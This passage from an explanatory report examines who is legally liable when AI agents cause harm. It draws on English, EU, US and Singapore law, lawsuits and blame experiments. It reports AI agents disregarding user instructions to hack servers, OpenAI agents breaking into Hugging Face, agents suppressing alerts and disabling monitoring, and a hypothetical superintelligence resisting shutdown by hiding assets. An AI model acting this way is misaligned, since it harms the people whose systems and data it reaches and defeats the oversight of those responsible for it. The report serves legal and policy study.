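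These sanctions work only if people can enforce them. When a company refuses to pay a fine, a court can order its bank to hand over the money, and directors who defy the court may go to prison. A superintelligence that could stop people from switching it off could probably also hide its money and move to computers in another country. It would comply only if it still needed something that people could withhold, such as electricity, or if it already accepted the court's authority. Its developers would have to train it to accept that authority before releasing it, while they could still change it.

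## Whom does the law hold liable today?

Nobody can sue an AI system in England, Singapore or the United States, because it is not a legal person. Anyone harmed by an AI agent has to sue a person or company instead, and usually has to prove that the defendant was careless. Some rules make companies pay even if they were careful, but those rules cover little of the damage that AI agents did in 2026.

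The case of the agent that broke into a server to book a class shows how the rules differ. The user, called Alice in IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), had told her agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. The deployer that sold her the agent had built it on another developer's model. The deployer's terms of use made users responsible for whatever the agent did. The cloud company that stored her data had standard security measures. The break-in prolonged an outage of the company's service, and some customers whose files leaked lost money to identity thieves.

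Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a similar alleged case in Australia, in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

### Proving that someone was careless

The people whose files leaked have no contract with the deployer, the developer or Alice, so their most obvious claim is negligence. But it is not certain that any of the three owed them a duty of care.

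The Singapore lawyers who discussed the case for IMDA agreed that damage was foreseeable, but noted that the deployer might not have a close enough relationship with these strangers. If it owed a duty to everyone whose data its agent might reach, it would owe one to the whole world. Some of the lawyers suggested that control over the agent could create a duty. This is the better view, since drivers owe a duty to anyone they might run over, including strangers.

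The lawyers also listed what each party could have done. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed how often it failed to do so. The deployer could have tested for the same failures and given Alice a way to approve risky steps. The lawyers proposed holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had done about as much as one can expect of such a user by telling the agent to check with her. She could have stayed up to watch it, but then she would have had no reason to delegate the booking. If the developer and the deployer also took reasonable care, nobody was negligent and the victims would have to bear their own losses.

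A careless defendant is liable only for types of harm that it could have foreseen, but it usually doesn't need to have been able to foresee how the harm would come about. In the leading British case, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The boy won because the workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though they couldn't have foreseen the explosion.

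One of the lawyers' examples is a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The company that deployed it may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent would lose money. Whether the company is liable depends heavily on how a court describes the harm, because losing a client's money through bad trades is not obviously the same type of harm as stealing a stranger's.

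A defendant in Alice's case could argue that hacking was an abnormal escalation for an agent that books classes. But the lawyers met between March and May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a company that sold the same agent today would find it harder to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

#### What English lawyers expect

English courts have yet to decide such a case. The fullest guide is a Legal Statement on unintended harm caused by AI, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the Statement is not legally binding, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find it persuasive. The Statement's main conclusion, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), is that existing contract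 and negligence law can deal with most cases.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce thinks the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build on, is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from uses it could not foresee.

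These two views are compatible, because an unexpected use of a machine differs from unexpected behaviour by the machine. If a farmer used a chatbot to design a dam and the dam burst, the developer could say that it never expected anyone to do this. But Alice used her agent for an ordinary booking, which its terms of use allowed. The agent made the booking in an unexpected way, so the developer cannot argue that she used it unusually.

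The taskforce also thinks a company may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has already issued software updates to reduce risks. This could discourage updates, since a deployer that maintains its agent might take on more responsibility than one that abandons it. Professionals such as lawyers and doctors could also be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

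A negligence claim may not suit the leak victims in any case. English courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as money lost to identity thieves, unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility toward the claimant. Data protection law may give the victims a better claim.

#### Proving what caused the harm

A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This can be impossible when many agents are involved. Suppose five companies carelessly send agents to a hospital's website. Each company's agents make 200 requests a second, and the site crashes at 600. If any one company had sent no agents, the site would still have received 800 requests a second and crashed, so each company can say that it made no difference. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not hold each company liable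 for materially contributing to the damage, as they already do in some industrial disease cases.

The claimant still has to find out what went wrong. The taskforce thinks this is no harder with AI than with other complicated subjects. Some of IMDA's lawyers thought it could be nearly impossible, because the fault may lie in the training data rather than the code, and the developer may keep both secret. The agent's written reasoning suggests clearer instructions from Alice would not have helped, but a court could not be sure the reasoning was accurate.

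If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, according to Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios. The inference is strongest when one company made and operated the whole car. Alice's agent also clearly malfunctioned, but a court cannot tell from the break-in alone whether the developer or the deployer was careless.

### When a machine replaces an employee

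If a warehouse worker carelessly drives a forklift into a visitor's car, the warehouse company is normally vicariously liable. The UK taskforce thinks this rule does not extend to AI, because an employer is vicariously liable only for a person who is also liable, and an AI system cannot be liable. If an AI system were driving the forklift, the visitor would have to prove that the company itself or one of its employees was careless. A company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing people with AI systems.

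Certain duties prevent this. Hospitals have a duty to treat patients safely, and employers have a duty to provide a safe system of work. Neither can escape it by handing the job to someone else. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks a hospital is likely to be liable if AI harms a patient the hospital had a duty to protect, even if the decision to use AI was not negligent. If a hospital's AI agents had given the warfarin patient her overdose, she might not have needed to work out which agent made the mistake.

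The leak victims would have trouble finding a duty of this kind. IMDA's lawyers also discussed *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the rule in that case, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto the land has to pay for the damage if it escapes, even without negligence. Some lawyers found this a useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, but others were reluctant to call AI agents dangerous things. A court would also have to extend a rule about land to cover an agent that reaches other computers through the internet.

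### The European Union's rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A manufacturer has to pay for harm that a defect in its product causes, however careful it was.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm this behaviour causes.

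This largely avoids Matthias's problem. If the company in the driverless taxi example had also made its cars, it could not escape liability by showing that the cars had learned on their own to swerve into the bus lane. The cyclist's family would not have to prove that an engineer should have known this could happen. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates they still control.

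The family would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the family has a plausible case, it can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.
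- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the family only has to show that the car was probably defective, or that a defect probably caused the death. The court then presumes the point, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it.

#### The defence that nobody could have found the defect

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances.

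The defence could matter a great deal for machines that are more capable than their makers. A German case under the previous directive, which had a similar defence, suggests how courts may limit it. A reusable mineral water bottle exploded because of a tiny crack and injured a child. The bottler argued that no inspection could have found every crack. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence because the industry already knew that such bottles could crack and explode. On this reasoning, the defence fails if anyone could have known about that kind of danger, even if no one could have found the flaw in the particular bottle.

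AI developers now know that agents sometimes break rules to finish a task. If courts follow the German reasoning, a developer could not use the defence just because it missed one particular way an agent could break them. It would have a stronger case if its system failed in a way that no researcher had thought of. Such failures become more likely as AI systems acquire knowledge that people lack.

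#### Harm the directive does not cover

The directive would barely help in Alice's case. Only individuals can claim, so the cloud company gets nothing. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not solely for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of personal data files. A leak is not in itself any of these, and neither is money lost to identity thieves. A customer might recover something if the agent had deleted her family photographs and she had no copy. The directive does not require fault, but it is designed for machines that injure people or damage their belongings, and most of the known victims of AI agents in 2026 were organisations whose computers the agents had entered.

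Those victims must rely mainly on national law, which usually requires fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made such claims easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025. Britain, which has left the EU, has its own no-fault law on defective products, though how far that law covers software is unclear.

### Can an American company blame the machine?

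The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so victims mostly rely on state law. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. A plaintiff would then have to show that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or protected its system. Negligence is hard to prove while the industry has few settled safety standards. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies toward better precautions, as it has in computer security.

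A California law, AB 316, stops any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada's argument, as the tribunal understood it, would fail under this rule, and so would a claim by Alice's deployer that the agent alone was responsible for the break-in.

AB 316 does not make the deployer strictly liable, however. Although the deployer cannot defend itself by blaming the agent, it can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. It can therefore still argue that it took every reasonable precaution and that no company could have expected the harm. For a highly capable machine, this argument is more important than blaming the agent.

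Plaintiffs can also argue that an AI system is a defective product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Hawley compared AI systems to a toy car that breaks and injures a child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

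Calling something a product does not remove the need to prove fault. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes the bill as making developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care", which is a negligence test. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee lists other grounds, such as failing to warn customers or breaking an express promise about the product. The bill would let individuals and the federal and state attorneys general sue. It would help victims mainly by ending the argument over whether software is a product.

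### Is it hacking if nobody meant to break in?

If Alice had broken into the server herself, she would have committed a crime. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. When an AI agent breaks in, a court has to decide who accessed the computer and whether that person intended to.

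The first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under this law was the Ninth Circuit, in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Perplexity's Comet browser, whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon for its users. A lower court issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from letting the assistant do this, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled it on August 4, 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either the federal act or California's own hacking law. The ruling did not finally decide the case.

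Stockopedia reported that one of the judges had asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. The court could decide the appeal without answering that question because it treated the user as the one who accessed the site.

If a court reasoned in the same way about the booking agent, it would find that Alice, not the deployer, had accessed the cloud company's server. But Alice had not meant to break in, and had told the agent to ask her first, so she would not have had the necessary intent, and neither she nor the deployer would have violated the act.

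A court might treat Alice's case differently. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI litigation, quotes the judges' description of Perplexity's assistant, which sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The judges concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". Alice's agent, however, disregarded her instructions and chose to break in. The more an agent decides for itself, the less convincing it is to say that the user accessed a computer through it.

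Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem over knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A technical fault led one company's trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court decided whether that company had known about the mistake by considering what its programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known about it, so the court let the trades stand. IMDA's lawyers doubt that this approach would work for AI agents, because agents may do things that no programmer or user considered.

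#### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives OpenAI less protection because OpenAI itself developed, deployed and used the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so there was no separate customer who could have accessed the servers. It is harder to determine what OpenAI knew.

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to access them. LASST uses AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. AB 316 removes that defence, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew about the break-in, which OpenAI says it discovered days afterward.

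LASST is also an unusual plaintiff, because as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. AB 316 applies to AI that has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that the law does not apply here. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST claims the right to sue under the state's unfair competition law. That law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and OpenAI may well dispute that LASST has. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

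#### A bill that would reduce the need for intent

In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal hacking law to agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

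Whether Alice would be liable depends on whose recklessness counts. Her agent arguably acted recklessly, but she did not. Hawley wrote in an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users would be liable if they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". That standard would protect a user as careful as Alice.

The developer test is close to negligence, but it could lead to prison as well as damages. A company that advertises or measures its model's hacking ability could not deny having reason to know about it, so the model's capability would count against the company. OpenAI was measuring that ability when its agents escaped. A company might therefore test less to avoid learning what its model can do, although the words "had reason to know" limit how far ignorance would help.

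Congress has not passed this bill or the AI LEAD Act. Both will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

### Contracts that make the customer responsible

While senators try to make developers liable, some companies use contracts to pass responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that under the updated commercial terms of one of the largest AI providers, business customers are "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The terms that Alice accepted similarly pass responsibility to an individual.

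Such a clause does not bind people who never agreed to it, so the leak victims can still sue the deployer or the developer. The clause does affect who bears the cost in the end, particularly if the deployer has also agreed to reimburse the developer. Under such an agreement, if a court orders the developer to pay the victims $400,000, the deployer bears the whole amount, although it may have had no way to inspect the model. If the deployer can afford only $50,000, the developer bears the remaining $350,000.

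These contracts can be reasonable between large companies that know the risks and can negotiate a price for them. They are harder to justify for Alice, who could only accept the terms or go without the agent. IMDA's lawyers worried that if every company disclaims responsibility, users will bear the risk despite knowing least about it. Singapore and some other countries limit such disclaimers by law. Users also learn very little about what to guard against from a warning that an agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions".

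### Official responses to the 2026 break-ins

American officials have mostly tried to change how companies behave rather than get money for victims. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company a public nuisance, a danger to the whole community. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

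Bonta's office counts at least 80 cyber incidents, but no court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The public nuisance claim does not require showing that OpenAI meant to hack anyone, so it avoids the main weakness of LASST's lawsuit.

Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, he wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about Hugging Face, which suggests that others may sue.

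In November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including access to an Australian government healthcare database and the false report to the Philadelphia police. Like LASST, these groups want a court order, not damages.

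At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, argued at a panel for congressional staff that the question would be how the company behaved, not whether the model was responsible (Keith 2026, *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*). A Senate hearing on September 30 ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

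Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish standards and best practices for securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). A victim suing a company for negligence could then cite a published standard that the company had ignored, although the bill itself is not a liability rule.

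The EU's main tool is its AI Act, which already lets regulators fine companies for certain failures to disclose or label their use of AI. According to Axios, more consequential rules for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. Fines under the Act do not compensate the people whose data an agent leaked.

### Which claims become harder as machines improve?

A more capable machine makes some things easier to prove and others harder. The table compares the main rules.

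| Rule | Does the victim have to prove fault? | Effect of a more capable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Harder to show which precaution would have worked |
| Vicarious liability | Yes, but an employee's fault is enough | Applies less often as machines replace employees |
| Duties that a hospital or employer cannot delegate | Usually not the defendant's own carelessness in using AI | Little change |
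| EU product liability | No, but a defect is necessary | The manufacturer may find it easier to show that nobody could have discovered the defect |
| American hacking law | Yes, usually intention or knowledge | Harder to connect the agent's choices to a person's intention |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | Yes, recklessness or a lack of reasonable safeguards | Easier to show that the developer knew of the danger |

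In a negligence case today, an engineer can testify that a competent company would have blocked the agent's access to other servers or monitored it. If the agent can get around every safeguard engineers know of, no expert can name one that would have stopped it. The victim would have to argue instead that a reasonable company would not have released the agent. Courts have much less experience with such claims, and a judge may hesitate to rule that releasing a product was unreasonable when millions of people benefit from it.

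Victims could also struggle to prove what happened. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An agent that can do this could leave a victim with no record of the break-in, or with a false one. The EU's presumptions would help an injured person in that position, but the cloud company in Alice's case could not use them.

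IMDA's lawyers discussed making several companies strictly liable for what an agent does. One company would pay the victim and then recover the others' shares from them. Supporters thought this would spare victims a technical dispute and encourage companies to build safer agents. Critics objected that companies could face unlimited claims, that users might become careless, and that a developer that invested in safety would pay the same as one that did not.

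The last objection is only partly right. A safer agent does less damage, so its developer would pay less over time even if it were liable for every accident. To limit the claims, the lawyers suggested capping damages or applying strict liability only to high-risk uses. They also considered limiting liability by how many steps separate the harm from the agent. In Alice's case, the cloud company whose server the agent attacked might then be able to claim damages, but the customers who lost money later, when criminals used their data, might not.

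## Whom do people blame when AI causes harm?

People mostly blame whoever chose the harmful act, even if that was an AI system, but they blame a person more than an AI system for the same choice. These judgements matter in court because American juries often decide how to divide fault.

### The hacked bank accounts

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five online experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning crime. The system decides that the best way is to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

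Participants rated Henry and the AI system separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each caused the loss, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen it. The 50 people in the first experiment gave the AI system an average blame rating of 78 and Henry 45. The effect size was 0.66, meaning the average gap between the two ratings was about two-thirds as large as the typical variation in that gap across participants.

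Two further experiments, with about 320 people, varied who decided to hack the bank. In one version, Henry tells the system to do it. In another, he only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the system decides by itself to seek money and influence. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, with the AI system giving the instructions and a person doing the hacking.

| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI system | Effect size |
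|---|---|---|---|
| A person told the AI to hack, and it did | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| A person asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| The AI told a person to hack, and the person did | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| The AI asked for money, and the person chose to hack | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

Participants blamed the AI system less when it followed an instruction (47) than when it chose the crime itself (74). Following an instruction made much less difference for a person (87 versus 94). Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought a person was freer to refuse than the AI system was, though the researchers did not measure this directly.

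Participants gave Henry a blame rating of 49 even when he had only talked about his political plans. Some may have chosen a number near the middle because they were unsure. He was also the only person in the story they could blame.

The fourth experiment added the system's developer. In the misuse version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI system chose to hack, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants thought the developer contributed about as much to the loss as Henry did in the misuse version, and about as much as the AI system did when it chose to hack. They blamed Henry most in the misuse version, although they thought the developer was better able to foresee the loss. Adding the developer lowered Henry's ratings but hardly changed the AI system's.

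Carro and Lagnado say these results conflict with the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held a human responsible when the AI system acted on its own. But Matthias wrote about cases where nobody was careless, and the developer in this study's story either ignored its tests or never ran them. To test his claim, the story would need a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution.

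The fifth experiment described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, Henry's blame was 28, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment, although he had done the same thing. The exact ratings mean little, since they depend on how the story describes the machine. The difference in ratings between an AI that obeys and one that chooses is more reliable, because it appeared in three experiments with different participants.

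### Working with an AI system instead of a colleague

A month later, four experiments seemed to point the other way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people about a two-member team that approves bank loans. An audit finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants, but the story doesn't indicate which member made it. Some participants read that the team was two people, and others that it was a person and an AI system. All participants then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible one human member was.

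| Mistake, and whose responsibility participants rated | Partner is a colleague | Partner is an AI system | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, their own | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| Falsified financial information, another employee's | 51 | 65 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers, another employee's | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| Loans that customers could not repay, their own | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| Discrimination, another employee's | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |
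| Discrimination, their own | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |

This effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical variation within a group. With an effect size of 0.5, a randomly chosen participant who read about an AI partner would assign the human more responsibility than a randomly chosen participant from the other group would about 64% of the time. The human's share rose in all six comparisons, even when participants were judging themselves and had a motive to blame the machine.

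Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. They think people see an AI system as bound by its instructions and the bank's rules, and so assume that the employee had the real choice. In the second experiment, participants rated which team member acted more independently. The employee scored about 18 points higher when paired with an AI system than with another person. This difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which responsibility shifted, so more than half of the shift has some other explanation. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have called the employee independent to justify a judgement they had already made.

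Feeling threatened by AI at work did not explain the shift, and neither did how much of a mind participants thought the AI system had. The results would have been more convincing if Nyilasy and colleagues had registered their plans in advance.

They treat an even split as correct, because the story gave no reason to suspect either member. This is doubtful when one member is an AI system. A bank employee can often reject a computer's recommendation, so it may be reasonable to expect more of the employee.

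The two sets of experiments are compatible. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI system had chosen to hack the bank, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues did not specify who had made the mistake. People seem to blame the machine when they know it made the choice, and to lean towards blaming the human when they don't know.

Older experiments, many of them about driverless cars, also produced conflicting results. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the car less. A year later, Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. In Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants blamed a robot less than they blamed a person or a company that made the same farming decision.

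In the driving studies, people compared a human and a machine that did much the same job. The 2026 experiments separate choosing a crime from carrying it out, and one of them also includes the developer. This separation matters more for AI agents than for cars because users often give an agent a goal and let it choose the method. The newer results do not explain why the two driving studies disagreed.

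### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Unlike the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Much of the blame fell on the operators, even though the people who designed the panel had made their mistake an easy one to make.

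The loan experiments suggest how a moral crumple zone could form, since people may assume that the human was in control. But the story left out how much control the employee had. Blaming her would be unfair if the bank gave her ten seconds to check each of the AI system's decisions, but it might be fair if she had an hour and the authority to reject them.

A jury could also blame the wrong person because the law does not let it blame the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases each. In one case, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, and the manuscript's contents leak. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Of the participants, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at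 least one of their two cases. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

Three participants began with the same percentages in the manuscript case but ended with different ones.

| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, second time | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
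| Second participant, second time | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, second time | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI system's whole share of the fault to the company, while the second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third multiplied the author's share by two and a half, although the author had done nothing different. Many American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. There, the change would reduce the author's compensation for a $100,000 loss by $15,000.

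In 73% of the judgements that had put some fault on the AI system, participants moved at least part of it to the victim or the user. This includes people like the second participant, who kept everyone's relative blame the same. Without them, the figure falls to 27%, which is a better estimate of how often people came to judge the victim or user more harshly. Some of these people may just have changed their minds. The study can't rule this out because it had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the law.

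### Blame without consciousness

People can blame a machine without thinking that it feels anything. Noh (2025), in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, combined the results of earlier psychological experiments and found that people treat some AI systems as moral agents, able to do right or wrong, without believing that they have consciousness or free will. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, but considered a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

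Noh also found that when people hold an AI system responsible, they usually hold its users, programmers and manufacturers responsible too, even if they don't think these people did anything wrong. That is closer to strict liability than to a finding of fault. This tendency may help explain why Henry still received a blame rating of 49 when he had only mentioned his campaign.

Despite Noh's finding, a machine's apparent mind may still affect blame. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people blamed an AI system more if they thought it had a humanlike mind. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no such link, but they asked about the AI systems that participants used in daily life, not the one in the story. In the loan experiments, an AI system's apparent mind did not clearly affect how much responsibility people assigned to the human.

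Joo points out that an AI system is a convenient target for blame because it does not suffer the usual consequences. A company that makes its agents seem more human might therefore deflect some criticism onto them, whether or not it intends to.

### Do people fear the machine or its users?

Americans are more worried about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm by itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Rogue agents were in the news at the time, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which surveyed 2,051 adults earlier in September, found that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people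 would use it to harm others.

The 52% may also have been worried about autonomous agents, since Quinnipiac made people choose which worried them more. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Fear is also different from blame. Someone may worry more about criminals because they expect more crimes than accidents, and still blame the developer for an accident. Americans would probably not give AI companies the benefit of the doubt, since 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

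### Would people blame a more autonomous machine?

Stuart and Kneer expect people to blame AI systems more as these systems approach human-level intelligence. The bank experiments only partly support this. When the AI system chose the crime itself, people blamed it more and Henry less, but blame hardly shifted further when the system also chose its own goal. People also rated the developer similarly whether the system followed orders or chose the crime, though the developer's own conduct differed between those two versions.

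This suggests that as agents take over more decisions, blame will move from users to machines, while developers will keep a large share. If Nyilasy and colleagues are right, employees who work with AI should also get less blame once people see AI systems as free to make their own decisions.

Both predictions rest on studies in which paid participants from a few English-speaking countries read short invented stories online. The stories state as fact what the AI system decided, but after a real incident the company often controls most of the evidence. Real jurors also hear lawyers from both sides and have to agree on a verdict.

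A survey cannot settle who deserves blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) notes that people blame machines even though scholars consider this inappropriate, and the scholars could be right no matter how many people disagree.

The stories also offer little evidence about whom people would blame when a machine is more capable than its makers. Participants in the developer experiment learned that proper testing could have revealed the danger. A story about a superintelligence would need a developer that ran every known test and a machine that hid its abilities. If people blamed that developer as much as the one that skipped its tests, careful companies would become the scapegoats Danaher worries about, and developers would have less reason to be careful.

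## What can liability do when the harm is too large to pay for or the AI cannot be stopped?

The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only about harm it could pay for. No AI company could compensate the families of a million people killed by its system, and nobody would be left to sue if a disaster killed everyone.

### How bankruptcy limits deterrence

Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion trains a model that has a 0.01% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

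0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion.

But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so the most it can expect to pay is

0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million.

A $50 million safety measure that removed the risk would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but leave the company $40 million worse off. The company would also have no financial reason to care whether the disaster caused $10 trillion or $20 trillion of damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court cannot make it pay money it does not have.

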